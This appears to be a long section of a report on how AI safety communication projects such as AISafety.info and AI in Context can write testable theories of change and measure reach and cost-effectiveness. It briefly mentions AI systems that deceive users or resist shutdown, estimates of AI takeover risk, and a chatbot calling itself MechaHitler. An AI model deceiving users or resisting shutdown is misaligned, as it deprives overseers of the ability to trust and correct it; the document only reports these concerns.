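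### Understanding without a policy demand

Campaigns for a pause or a ban assume that their organisers have chosen the right policy. Some people in AI safety are much less sure, and may think that better company practices would do more good than a ban, or that a badly written treaty would make things worse. They can still make a more cautious argument, that a public that understands AI will help under most assumptions about strategy. Someone who knows that developers cannot fully predict their systems' behaviour is better placed to judge a pause, a testing law or a company's assurances. An informed public is also more likely to notice if the people who worry about AI are wrong. The Existential Risk Observatory (2022) expected informing the debate to bring more talent as well, which could help even without new laws.

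A small calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose that a campaign for a specific policy is worth 9 units if the policy is right and does 3 units of harm if it is wrong, while a purely informative project is worth 2 units either way. The units and values are illustrative. If the chance that the policy is right is *p*, the campaign's expected value is

*9p − 3(1 − p) = 12p − 3*

which exceeds 2 only when *p* is above about 42%. Someone who is 80% sure that a pause is right should campaign for it. Someone who is 30% sure should stick to informing people. Much of the disagreement between explainers and campaigners may come down to *p*, and to how much harm they think a wrong policy would do.

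The doubtful assumption is that information is worth 2 units at all. Officials and the public certainly lack information about AI. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, suggests that most of the public hold the false belief from the example video and tend to react appropriately when someone corrects them. But the post's only evidence of how people react is its author's impression. Nobody seems to have shown that voters or officials make better decisions about AI when they understand it better.

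There is some evidence against this case. Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian told García Martínez, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now brings up next steps much earlier. Warnings about AI may also have helped create the AI companies, as one of Bergal's commenters suggested. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

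An informative project can address the first problem by offering several next steps and letting viewers choose. The second problem is harder to address, because an accurate account of AI risk has to explain how powerful the technology might become.

### The few people with influence

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* identifies the target audience as the 100 to 1,000 people who most influence AI policy worldwide, including advisers, senior officials and top journalists. Its author estimates that most have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Each has to learn that serious people see a big problem, then become convinced, then push for safety, and finally keep pushing when it requires sacrifice. The author counts about three members of the US Congress at the last stage.

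The potential benefit is large if leaders can be persuaded to act. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tentatively estimated that the risk of an AI takeover is about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is now, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He has since lowered his estimate of the difference. His estimates cover what political will would achieve, but not whether articles and meetings can produce it.

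Some projects have reached powerful politicians. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development quickly gets out of hand. We can't tell from this whether it changed any of his decisions. US Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in February 2026, and has since become one of the main political voices on the subject. But he had spent his career attacking billionaires and their political power, so he might have taken up the cause without that meeting.

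Persuading officials is also slow. The essay cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who found that long doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that one meeting will achieve almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent sources. Half of the politicians ControlAI met signed, but that figure can't be compared directly with the doorstep result. A politician can sign a statement without changing many opinions, and those who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who refuse.

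*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* made the opposite prediction in early 2025. It argued that policymakers, researchers and people who follow AI online had already made up their minds, so trying further to persuade them would have almost no value, and that the general public was a much better audience. The post was mainly about the United States, but in Britain, at least, ControlAI later won over many politicians who had never heard of the risk.

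The most practical way for an information project to apply this theory is to equip people who already have access. During a meeting, García Martínez has to choose the explanation or example most likely to persuade the other person. An accurate two-page explainer might be more useful to her than to 10,000 casual readers. Its makers would need to ask advocates and officials whether they use it, since the number of views would be very weak evidence of its usefulness.

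### Quiet work or public campaigns

For years, most people in AI safety preferred to work through officials and companies because they thought public attention might start a race to build superintelligence. The founding of OpenAI suggests that they had a point. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this quiet work with parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU has since postponed parts of the act. Concessions won in private have few voters to defend them when the government changes.

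Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks a popular movement would be worse. In his view, the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could lose both. He also expects a broad coalition to drop the concern about extinction in favour of demands that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres. Others fear that public campaigns would make AI a partisan issue or attract violent people.

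Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, that organised groups will shape what it passes, and that people who worry about extinction will have their concerns left out if they stay out of ordinary politics. Leicht and McCoy could agree that voters care most about jobs and children, but they disagree about whether joining those voters would get extinction onto the agenda or push it off.

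Critics also say the field is insular. Transformer reports that 17 prominent AI safety experts, surveyed two years earlier about the community's big mistakes, complained mainly of overly theoretical argument and insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers, funders and company staff in Berkeley and San Francisco who share offices, friends and sometimes partners, and warns that they can mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer is itself connected to this circle through its main funder, Coefficient Giving. An argument that persuades everyone in a communicator's office may do so because they are alike, and the poor results of extinction messages with the general public suggest that this has happened.

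Some organisations also hide what they think. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten groups, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. The drafters named no specific risk in the final text because they feared officials would dismiss it. This may be sensible for a first letter, but an official who hears only about "unacceptable risks" cannot become concerned about a particular one.

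Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, argues that the field also has too few people to deliver its message. In 2025 he used the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on US AI governance to count the equivalent of about 202 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He left out his own ten staff because funders had turned the group down and he expected the staff to leave. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3 to 1. He has not published the list of names, and he sorted people largely by job title, so an analyst who spends half the week in Congress might count as a researcher.

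He argues that research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so it is worth little when there are few advocates to use it. The industry has more people. García Martínez quotes his count of 299 federal lobbyists for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though many of them probably worked on tax or privacy rather than AI. In Britain, lgonza found that the department responsible for AI met nearly nine industry representatives for every person from outside the industry.

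The ratio of researchers to advocates does not by itself show that the field has too few advocates. Many policy proposals turn out to be useless or harmful, so it might be reasonable to study many for each one promoted. To choose between funding another advocate and another researcher, a funder needs to know what each would achieve. Even García Martínez, who wants far more advocacy, would not make the ratio itself the main goal.

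### Whether public concern has become policy

Public concern about AI is now widespread. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey of the British public, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. In a 2026 NBC News poll, American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

Politicians have begun to respond. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator is running. In Britain, MPs from several parties tabled an amendment in March 2026 that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security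 threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described a similar push in the House of Lords, led by the former MP Luciana Berger with ControlAI.

These are only proposals, and the House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. A bill from one senator and one representative can get attention even if it has little chance of passing. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that 40 members of Congress, or about 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. It says the number doubles roughly every 5.5 months, but a rise from a handful in early 2023 to 40 in mid-2026 implies a doubling time closer to a year. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million to support candidates who favour the industry.

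When governments have acted on public concern, they have tended to choose risks that voters already recognise. The main AI risk on the agenda at the last G7 summit was child safety. The ministers' declaration mentioned cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but not loss of control. This roughly fits the research on salience, and it suggests that general concern about AI may not produce laws to prevent extinction. A project that aims for such laws has to find out whether its audience worries more afterwards, and about which risks.

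## Writing a theory of change that can be tested

An evaluator can test a theory of change only if, before results come in, the team has written down what it expects to see at each step and what it would see if that step failed.

### The procedure

A team begins by naming the final result. PauseAI, for example, wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". Anyone could tell whether the halt had happened. Information projects often want something vaguer, such as a better-informed public, and could work for years without knowing whether they had achieved it. They can keep that aim, but they also need to name the last step they expect to observe, such as 20 readers a month starting a course on AI safety.

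The theory should next describe the audience narrowly enough for two members of the team to agree on whether a particular person fits. For example, "people who have just watched their first video about AI risk" helps a writer decide what to explain, while "the general public" is too broad to help.

The team then fills in the steps by working backwards from the result, asking each time what has to happen just before. For example, readers have to hear of a course before they can start it, and if they are supposed to hear of it from a link at the end of an article, they first have to read that far. A team that works forwards from what it already does can easily miss steps like this one.

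For each step, the team writes down why it expects people to take that step, in a sentence that could turn out to be false. For example, "Most people who arrive from a video will spend 15 minutes on an article" is easy to check, and someone on the team may already doubt it, whereas "Readers will find the site engaging" is hard to disprove.

Each step also needs an indicator, something the team can observe that would look different if the step had failed. The number of visitors, for example, can show whether people find a site, but not whether they understand it.

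Finally, the team decides what reading of each indicator would show that the step has failed, and by what date. It can often work this out from the final result. Suppose that a site has 10,000 visitors a month, that its team wants 20 of them to start a course, and that a tenth of the people who click through to the course enrol. These figures are illustrative. The share of visitors who have to click is

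*target ÷ (visitors × share of clickers who enrol) = 20 ÷ (10,000 × 0.1) = 2%*

If only 1% click, the site will send the course about ten students a month. The team would then have to double its visitors, find a course that more of them want, or accept a smaller result.

The measurement also has to be precise enough to show a failure. If a team quizzes 100 people who read an article and 100 who did not, and about half of each group answers correctly, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. An article with a real effect of 10 points could easily appear to have no effect. So the team should decide beforehand which results it will treat as unclear, and whether it would then pay for a larger survey.

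If a team waits until the data arrive to choose its thresholds, it can explain almost any number. If 0.5% of visitors click, the team might say that the wrong people came that month, or that reading matters more than clicking. Either explanation might be correct, but a funder who first hears it after a bad result has little reason to believe it.

### Questions that every public information project must answer

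Much of a testable theory of change for a public information project consists of answers to seven questions. Any answer can be a guess, as long as somebody writes it down.

- **Who is it for?** The answer should include what these people believe now. A page that suits a worried parent may bore a student of machine learning.
- **How will they find it?** They might come from a search engine, a link under a video or a teacher's reading list. The team should also say who controls that route, because a search company or a YouTuber can close it.
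- **What would they have read or watched otherwise?** If they would have found another good introduction, the project adds only the difference between the two.
- **What should they understand afterwards?** Three or four statements that a reader could accept or reject are enough, and the team can later turn them into survey questions.
- **Will they remember it?** The team should pick a date, such as a month after reading, and say how much it expects people to have kept.
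- **What will they do?** "Nothing in particular" is a legitimate answer for a project that only aims to inform, but the team then can't count enrolments or letters as its purpose when they happen to go up.
- **Who will keep the material current?** This needs a person's name and a budget. Readers expect a reference site to be up to date, while they can see from a video's date that it is old.

### AISafety.info: the aims and the audience

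Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started AISafety.info, which its team also calls Stampy. Volunteers built the site. In *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, the team offered up to five writers $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. By the time of *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*, in 2023, it had run two such fellowships and had 280 answers online. That year the team also applied for money on Manifund, a website where projects publicly request grants. The application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, lists about 300 answers and around $100,000 in earlier grants from two funders.

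The AISafety.info team told a reader of the application that it had written an article on its theory of change, and the fellowship announcement contains a short version. The short version is that newcomers to AI safety need to find the right part of a scattered literature, which few people know well. If one site can answer nearly any question, anyone can refer anyone else to it, so more newcomers will get a good start, people will save time, and research will make more progress. The broader version in the application is the cautious argument that a better understanding of AI risk helps under many different assumptions about strategy. This argument fits the site's editorial aims, which are to inform people about the risk of extinction without advocating a particular policy, and to represent every major position where researchers disagree.

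The two versions need different evidence. The team could test the first by asking experienced people how often they send someone the link, and whether they still have to answer the question themselves. The second depends on what readers understand, whether or not they ever do research.

The audience was a harder problem, because in 2023 the team wanted to inform "all audiences", from complete newcomers to people looking for a research project. One reader of the soft launch announcement read the section for newcomers as if they knew nothing about AI. Its first sentence said that AI systems had become increasingly capable, and the reader asked, "Capable of what?" The team agreed that the section needed more explanation, and replied that writing for everyone forced it to choose between leaving gaps and making the text too long. If the team had chosen a narrower audience, it would have settled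 many of those choices in advance.

The team later wrote two introductions for a reader whom AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request* describes as a reasonably smart member of the general public. The short one takes 16 minutes to read. The long one has 14 articles of three to five minutes each, or 42 to 70 minutes in total. This audience is much more clearly defined, though the site still serves others. Alignment Research Feed's *Your personalised AI Safety research feed* lists an AISafety.info article from 26 February 2026, "What is a representation theorem?", about the conditions under which a mathematician can describe someone's preferences with a utility function. Few busy laypeople will ask that question. The article may be very useful to students of decision theory, but the theory of change needs a separate chain of steps and indicators for them.

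### AISafety.info: what the visitor numbers left out

Rachel Weinberg commented on the Manifund application with the questions a funder ought to ask. She asked how many people visited the site, how long they stayed, what types of users it attracted, and how it helped them. She also asked whether it was just another way into the material on Miles's channel or useful to a different group of people.

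Steven Kaas, who led the writers, answered that the site had received 15,000 unique visitors in the past 30 days, and that this number was not much of a guide to the longer term. The team had focused on the content and made little effort to promote the site. He thought the site might have advantages over the channel, such as covering more topics, linking to more resources and suiting people who prefer text. These are sensible reasons to expect a different audience, but they don't show who the 15,000 visitors were or what they got from the site. The figure is also three years old, which is too old to judge the site by today.

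The table applies the procedure to one audience, people who come to the short introduction from one of Miles's videos. The team planned such a video and expected the introductions to get between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views. The assumptions, indicators and thresholds are illustrative.

| Step | Assumption | Indicator | Reading that shows failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers follow the link | The video leaves them with questions | Visits from the link | Fewer than 3,000 in the first 30 days |
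| They read to the end | Sixteen minutes is not too long | Share who reach the last paragraph | Under 20% in the first 30 days |
| They understand the main claims | The text works without background knowledge | Quiz scores, compared with people randomly given another text | Less than 10 points better, in a survey before the video comes out |
| They remember them | The explanation is clear enough to repeat | The same quiz a month later | Less than half of the effect remains |
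| Some take a next step | The site offers something that suits a beginner | Clicks to a course or group, and enrolments | Under 1% click in the first 30 days |
| The text stays accurate | The team can pay an editor | Date of the last expert check | No check for six months |

Failures in different rows need different fixes. If few viewers follow the link but those who do learn a lot, the team should work on promotion, not the text. If readers finish the article and learn nothing, more promotion would waste money.

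The team has tried to find out whether its writing works, mainly by asking for comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. That is a good way to find factual errors, but most readers of those forums are used to the vocabulary and can't easily tell where a beginner would get lost. More usefully, the team asked people who had shared one of the new introductions with friends or family what those readers had said about it, though friends may hold back criticism to be polite.

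On 20 March 2026, the AISafety.info homepage invited visitors to take a three-minute survey to help with the site's strategy and priorities, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*. Such a survey can help answer Weinberg's question about who uses the site, but it can't measure how much the site helps them because it has no comparison group.

The comparison in the third row matters because newcomers have many other introductions to choose from. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* lists many, including Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* and a series of blog posts by Holden Karnofsky. Someone who would otherwise have read one of these gains little from the site unless it is clearer or more up to date. AISafety.info points out that some of the introductions are more than five years old, and that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has little about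 the deep learning that modern systems depend on. But keeping the site more current requires continuing to pay people to update it.

### AISafety.info: paying for upkeep

AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive* was an undated appeal for $40,000. The site usually cost about $12,000 a month to run, but a skeleton crew had cut this to $6,000. The team expected the $40,000 to last three to four months, which fits the usual rate, but it would last nearly seven months at the reduced rate. One copy of the appeal shows $395 in donations, enough for about two days at the reduced rate.

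Larger donors have also supported the site. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends a grant of $47,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For 2026, the fund lists two sums for the site under the names of Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. One is $17,000, which would cover less than three months of the skeleton crew's costs. The site was still online in March 2026, but it's hard to plan regular updates on grants of this size.

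Other projects for beginners have similar trouble. In Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, Gavin Leech, who makes grants with other people's money through the platform, groups AISafety.info with BlueDot Impact and two other "top-of-funnel" projects, which find people at the very start of their involvement. Leech says that three of the four struggle to get money from institutions. This may be partly because funders can't see the people who first read about AI risk on a website as they can the researchers who come out of a mentorship programme.

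That makes a written theory more valuable to such a project when it asks for money. In the appeal, the team proposed a better chatbot, more videos for Miles, short videos, translations, outreach summits and more articles. Each has its own audience and could fail in its own way. A donor who likes the translations can't tell from the list who would read them or what result the team would consider disappointing.

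### What the site adds when people can ask a chatbot

Someone who wonders whether AI could cause human extinction can now ask ChatGPT, Claude or another general chatbot, so what they would otherwise have read has changed since the team started work.

One could argue that general chatbots make the site redundant. The team said in the fellowship announcement that most lists of frequently asked questions are either too long for readers to find their question or too short to include it. The site was supposed to avoid this with a search function and with answers that lead to further questions. A chatbot probably avoids it better, because readers can ask a question in their own words and follow up with "Capable of what?" The main arguments about AI risk also appear in many books, papers and blog posts, so a chatbot could probably explain most of them about as well if AISafety.info had never existed.

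The opposite argument is that chatbots depend on sites like AISafety.info, so the site can inform people who never visit it. Developers train chatbots on text that people wrote, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer. Short, accurate answers under clear headings are easy to find in a search. They could be especially useful on recent developments, or on objections that few researchers have answered in writing.

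The site's own chatbot shows that chatbots can use material of this kind when somebody builds them to do so. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that the chatbot displays a human-written answer whenever the site has one. If not, it searches a selected collection of AI safety articles and blog posts for relevant passages, gives them to a language model to summarise, and shows the summary with links to the sources. The team warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up. This example doesn't show whether ChatGPT or Claude makes much use of the site.

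The site has some advantages even if general chatbots never use it. People rarely ask about a danger they have never heard of, but a link under a video about it can reach them just after they learn of it. A written page is also the same for everyone, so experts can correct it and evaluators can test it. A chatbot's answer depends on how the user words the question and may change when the company releases a new model. The companies that train the most popular chatbots also have a commercial interest in how people see the risks of AI. That is a reason to want an independent source to check their chatbots against, even if the chatbots don't mislead anyone.

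The team could test both cases fairly cheaply. To find out whether the site is redundant, it could put 40 of the site's questions to several chatbots and ask specialists to grade the chatbots' answers and the site's without knowing which are which. If the chatbots do as well, the site's answers to those questions add little for anyone who would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

To find out whether the site helps chatbots, the team could write 40 new answers, publish a random 20 of them, and hold back the rest for three months. Just before publishing the rest, it would put all 40 questions to chatbots that search the web. If they answer the 20 published questions noticeably better than the other 20, the site is probably helping. If not, the new pages added little through search in those three months. The pages might still have an effect later, when companies train new models on them, but this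 test would miss it.

Visitor numbers can't show whether chatbots are spreading a site's information or have replaced it, because traffic would fall in both cases. People who get a good answer from a chatbot may never open the page it came from, so the site's influence could grow while its traffic falls. The team should choose an indicator of influence through chatbots before this happens, because bringing up that influence only after losing visitors will sound like an excuse. The share of chatbot answers that cite the site would be a start.

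The redundancy argument seems the stronger of the two for common questions, because many other sources cover them. The site probably adds most when people arrive from a video who would not have known what to ask, and when it answers new or difficult questions that other writers have neglected. A small team could reasonably stop adding other answers, as long as somebody keeps the existing ones accurate.

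### Common faults

Many theories of change contain only one path. AISafety.info's came close to this in 2023, when the team planned to reach the wider public through a video on Miles's channel. The team later relied on another of his videos to bring readers to the new introductions. It had some alternatives, including partnerships with other organisations and a possible mention on the news site Vox. Such alternatives are worth developing early, because two independent routes that each have a 50% chance of working give a 75% chance that at least one works. Two videos on the same channel aren't independent, since both fail if Miles is too busy to make them.

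AISafety.info also needs a second way to direct people to further steps. Its homepage links to AISafety.com, a partner site that lists courses and communities. According to *New homepage for AI safety resources*, the previous version of AISafety.com basically just gave users a lot of resources, and its team redesigned it to make newcomers more likely to take further steps. Before the redesign, AISafety.info could have done its own part well and still lost people at the partner site. A direct link to one beginners' course would have given them another option.

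A theory of change without dates can look reasonable long after it has stopped being useful. For example, a team may expect AI systems to overtake human researchers in three years but rely on newcomers who will need two to four years to become seriously involved, as many respondents did in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey. Without dates, the team may not notice this conflict, or that it might do better to write for people who can act sooner, such as journalists or officials.

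A team can also use dates to decide when to stop. In its appeal, AISafety.info promised donors "enough time to see how things play out" but did not say what to look for at the end. The team could have named one result it expected by the fourth month and said which of its new projects it would drop if that result did not appear.

Even a good theory of change is of little use if the team writes it for a grant application and never opens it again. One person should be responsible for comparing it with the indicators on the dates it specifies, and the team should reread it before starting anything new. The team will sometimes have good reasons to change a step or a threshold. When it does, it should keep the old version and record the date and reason for the change, so that a funder can see whether the change was made before or after the results.

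## Measuring reach and what it costs

Platforms count a project's audience automatically, so reach is usually the first number a team has and often the only one. These counts are easy to misread, even before the team compares them with costs.

### Views, visitors, watch time and subscribers

A view on YouTube used to mean that somebody had clicked on a video or watched past the first few seconds, which YouTube calls an "engaged view". Since 24 August 2026, YouTube (2026) has counted a view from the first frame in every format, even if the video starts by itself when someone rests a cursor on its thumbnail. PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* reports that Shorts, the platform's short clips, have followed the new rule since March 2025. A channel's views could therefore rise this autumn with no change in its audience. A team comparing this autumn with last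 spring should use engaged views for the autumn and ordinary views for the spring. Social Media Today adds that definitions vary even within a platform, so a total of YouTube and TikTok views has no clear meaning.

One person can account for ten views, so analytics tools also estimate the number of people, called unique viewers for videos and unique visitors for websites. Many websites recognise a returning visitor by a small file in the browser, so someone who reads on a phone and later on a laptop may count twice. YouTube's figure for new viewers has a similar weakness, because Google treats people as new if they use a private browser, have deleted their watch history or have not watched the channel for over a year. The count can also be too low, as when a teacher shows a video to a class of 30.

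Watch time adds up the minutes people spend on a video, so someone who leaves after five seconds adds almost nothing. But 60 people who watch for a minute each produce the same total as one person who watches for an hour, and nobody can learn much about AI risk in a minute. Watch time also doesn't measure whether viewers were paying attention. Teams that estimate it by multiplying average view duration by all views, including accidental ones, will get too many minutes, because YouTube calculates that average only for people who stayed to watch.

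Subscribers have asked to see more of a channel, which is some evidence of interest. They may never watch another video, though, and most viewers don't subscribe.

### The quality-adjusted viewer-minute

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to turn such counts into something donors could use to compare AI safety channels. Chen works at Manifund, and Abramovitch makes grants through it. Chen explains in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, the version in Manifund's newsletter, that videos were among the platform's most popular projects and that he wanted better estimates of their impact. Their model was GiveWell, which publishes detailed cost-effectiveness calculations for global health charities. The unit that Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, propose is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM:

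*QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm*

The first three terms estimate the minutes people watched. The other three are weights that the evaluator chooses.

Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person picked at random from the world, and higher for people who have more influence or money, or who are at a turning point in their careers. Abramovitch expects most values to fall between 1 and 10, but would give perhaps a billion to an audience of only the US president.

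Qf, the fidelity of the message, combines how well a video conveys its message with how important that message is. The average Rob Miles video scores 1. A video scores 1/4 if an evaluator would trade four minutes of it for one minute of the average Miles video.

Qm measures how well the message matches the evaluator's values. It runs from 1, for the message the evaluator most wants people to hear, to −1, for the opposite message. An evaluator who most wants viewers to take up AI safety careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would score the pause message 0.5. A video urging companies to develop AI as fast as possible might score −1, in which case every extra view would lower its total.

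The six-minute animation from earlier had 100,000 viewers, who watched half of it on average, and a budget of $10,000. That is 300,000 viewer-minutes, or 30 per dollar. With illustrative weights of 4 for the audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.8 for the message, the total becomes 480,000 QAVM, or 48 per dollar.

For real channels, Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video, and he assumed that people watched 33% of each. When creators sent him their own data, he used that instead. He counted spending, salaries and the market value of unpaid time as costs, and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors.

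He concluded that good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. Well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes did best, along with two projects that earn money, Drew Spartz's channel AI Species and the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. Other long podcasts and short clips did worse. 80,000 Hours' channel AI in Context scored well while spending over $100,000 on a video, compared with $10,000 to $20,000 for others. This counted against Chen's earlier idea that many cheap videos might be the best approach.

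### Comparison with advertising

Abramovitch compared his result with the price of attention elsewhere.

| Way of buying attention | Price | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Pay people the average global income to watch | $6 an hour | 10 |
| Promote an existing video on YouTube | $0.03 for about 15 seconds | 8 |
| Show an advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl | $8 million for 30 seconds, seen by 120 million people | 7.5 |

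Good channels' scores are 15 to 40 times any figure in the table, but they include the weights and the table's figures don't. Abramovitch adjusted only the Super Bowl figure, multiplying it by 3 for a mostly American audience to get about 24. In the comments he suggested that relative income would give the average American a weight of 7, which would bring the Super Bowl figure to about 53.

The comparison is fairer without the weights on either side. Abramovitch first estimated that Miles's channel had 31.6 million viewer-minutes and cost $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. That is four times as much viewing as a dollar of YouTube promotion would buy. The rest of the channel's apparent advantage came from an audience weight of 12.

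Miles's viewers may deserve a high weight because they chose to watch, unlike someone waiting for an advertisement to end. The advertising prices leave out the cost of making the advertisement, so they are most useful to a project that already has a good video. If its next video would produce fewer than eight minutes of viewing per dollar, the project could probably get more attention by promoting the old one.

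### AI in Context: what two videos cost

80,000 Hours has since published fuller figures for AI in Context. Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd introduced the channel in July 2025 as a way to inform, entertain and energise people about the risks of advanced AI, in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*. Its first long video retells the AI 2027 scenario. The second is about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, as 80,000 Hours' *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* explains. The figures below come from 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025), except for the last two rows, which are derived from the others.

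| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $50,000 | $64,000 |
| Total cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.42 |
| Minutes watched per dollar | 525 | 144 |

The retrospective gives $0.39 an hour for MechaHitler, while its rounded inputs give $0.42, a difference too small to affect any decision. Views of both videos averaged a little over nine minutes, so the first video cost less per hour almost entirely because more people started it. It also brought in about 197,000 subscribers, or one for every 45 views.

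The team could not have counted on this result. They had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. At nine minutes per view, that would have cost $20 to $68 per hour watched, roughly 200 to 600 times the actual cost. After the first video's success, Messinger, who runs the video programme, expected the next one to regress towards the mean, and it got less than a third as many views.

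The $160,000 also leaves out the years 80,000 Hours spent building the newsletter list it used to announce the first video to 500,000 people. The newsletter can't account for most of the 8.9 million views, and the share of people who clicked on the video rose as YouTube offered it to others. But the newsletter gave the channel a start that a new creator couldn't buy with the same budget.

### What an hour of viewing is worth

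80,000 Hours tried to compare an hour spent watching its videos with an hour spent reading its website. Video viewers are less likely to belong to its target audience and probably engage less deeply, but they are also less likely to have found the organisation some other way. The retrospective estimates that an hour of video is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading.

If an hour of viewing is worth 1/3 of an hour of reading, the AI 2027 video delivered the equivalent of a reading hour for $0.33. If it is worth 1/300, the cost was $33. The same range for the MechaHitler video is about $1.26 to $126. The MechaHitler video cost about four times as much per hour, but the estimates for each video vary by a factor of 100 depending on what an hour of viewing is worth. Even a tenfold error in the accounts would matter less than the choice between 1/3 and 1/300.

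This uncertainty hardly affects a comparison of the two videos, as long as an hour of each is worth about the same. It could easily decide a comparison between video and the website. If a reading hour costs $5 (an illustrative figure), the AI 2027 video is the better buy when an hour of it is worth more than

*cost of a video hour ÷ cost of a reading hour = 0.11 ÷ 5 = 1/45*

of a reading hour, and 1/45 is well inside the range.

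80,000 Hours replies that even at 1/300 the video would be cheap compared with other programmes it considers worthwhile. That may be right, but the range is the team's own judgement, and they admit in the retrospective that they lack good data on who is watching or whether the videos change what viewers do. The team plans to spend less on props, but it would probably gain more from a survey that narrowed the range.

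### Errors in the data

Abramovitch's ranking has a different weakness. Much of its data came from estimates that the creators later disputed. The largest correction came from Michaël Trazzi, who makes longer videos and posts interview clips on TikTok. He objected that Abramovitch had missed about 90% of the minutes people spent watching his clips, and had counted $24,000 of work when his grant had paid for only four weeks, or $8,000. Both corrections together raised his score from 18 to 389.

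Trazzi called both scores quality-adjusted, but the arithmetic only works without the quality weights, and he later described the score of 18 as unweighted. Abramovitch accepted corrections to the data but not to the cost. He reasoned that Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and that, at the $2,000 a week Trazzi had asked for, this time was worth $26,000 whether or not anyone had paid him.

| Assumptions about Trazzi's TikTok account | Minutes per dollar |
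|---|---|
| Abramovitch's original estimate, unweighted | 18 |
| Trazzi's correction, with four paid weeks as the cost | 389 |
| 4.15 million minutes, with all 13 weeks as the cost | 160 |
| The same, with Abramovitch's overall weight of 0.1 | 16 |
| The same, with Trazzi's own overall weight of about 1 | 160 |

Only the correction to the minutes is a matter of fact, and it raises the account's score about ninefold. The rest depends on how people value unpaid work and short clips.

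Trazzi also thought 33% was far too high for podcasts. Viewers watched about 40% of one of his good 12-minute videos, but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. If other podcasts are similar, the script overestimated their viewing minutes nearly threefold. For the Future of Life Institute's podcast, the script had also counted all 17 million views on the institute's channel. Trazzi found that only about one million were for the podcast itself, and most of the rest were for three short films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Abramovitch replied that he had used creators' real data wherever they sent it, and conceded that his estimate for the institute's podcast had a wide margin of error.

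Miles's case shows how far apart two reasonable estimates can be. He thought Abramovitch had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. He had received only about $300,000 in grants, and most of his viewers had seen him on Computerphile, a computing channel that the script had left out. But the $1 million figure included his unpaid years, and Computerphile has its own costs, so counting its viewers as free would overstate his cost-effectiveness.

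Scripts like Abramovitch's estimate watch time by counting every view as a third of the video's length. YouTube's new definition of a view makes these estimates even less reliable, because a view can now last a fraction of a second. An evaluator should ask creators for the watch time shown in their own accounts, and treat any estimate from public view counts as very rough.

### Unpaid work, income and paid promotion

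Abramovitch counts unpaid time because creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves, and few can work unpaid forever. This is right if a funder wants to know all the resources a project uses. A donor deciding on a single grant may also want to know how much viewing to expect for the money requested, so both figures are worth reporting.

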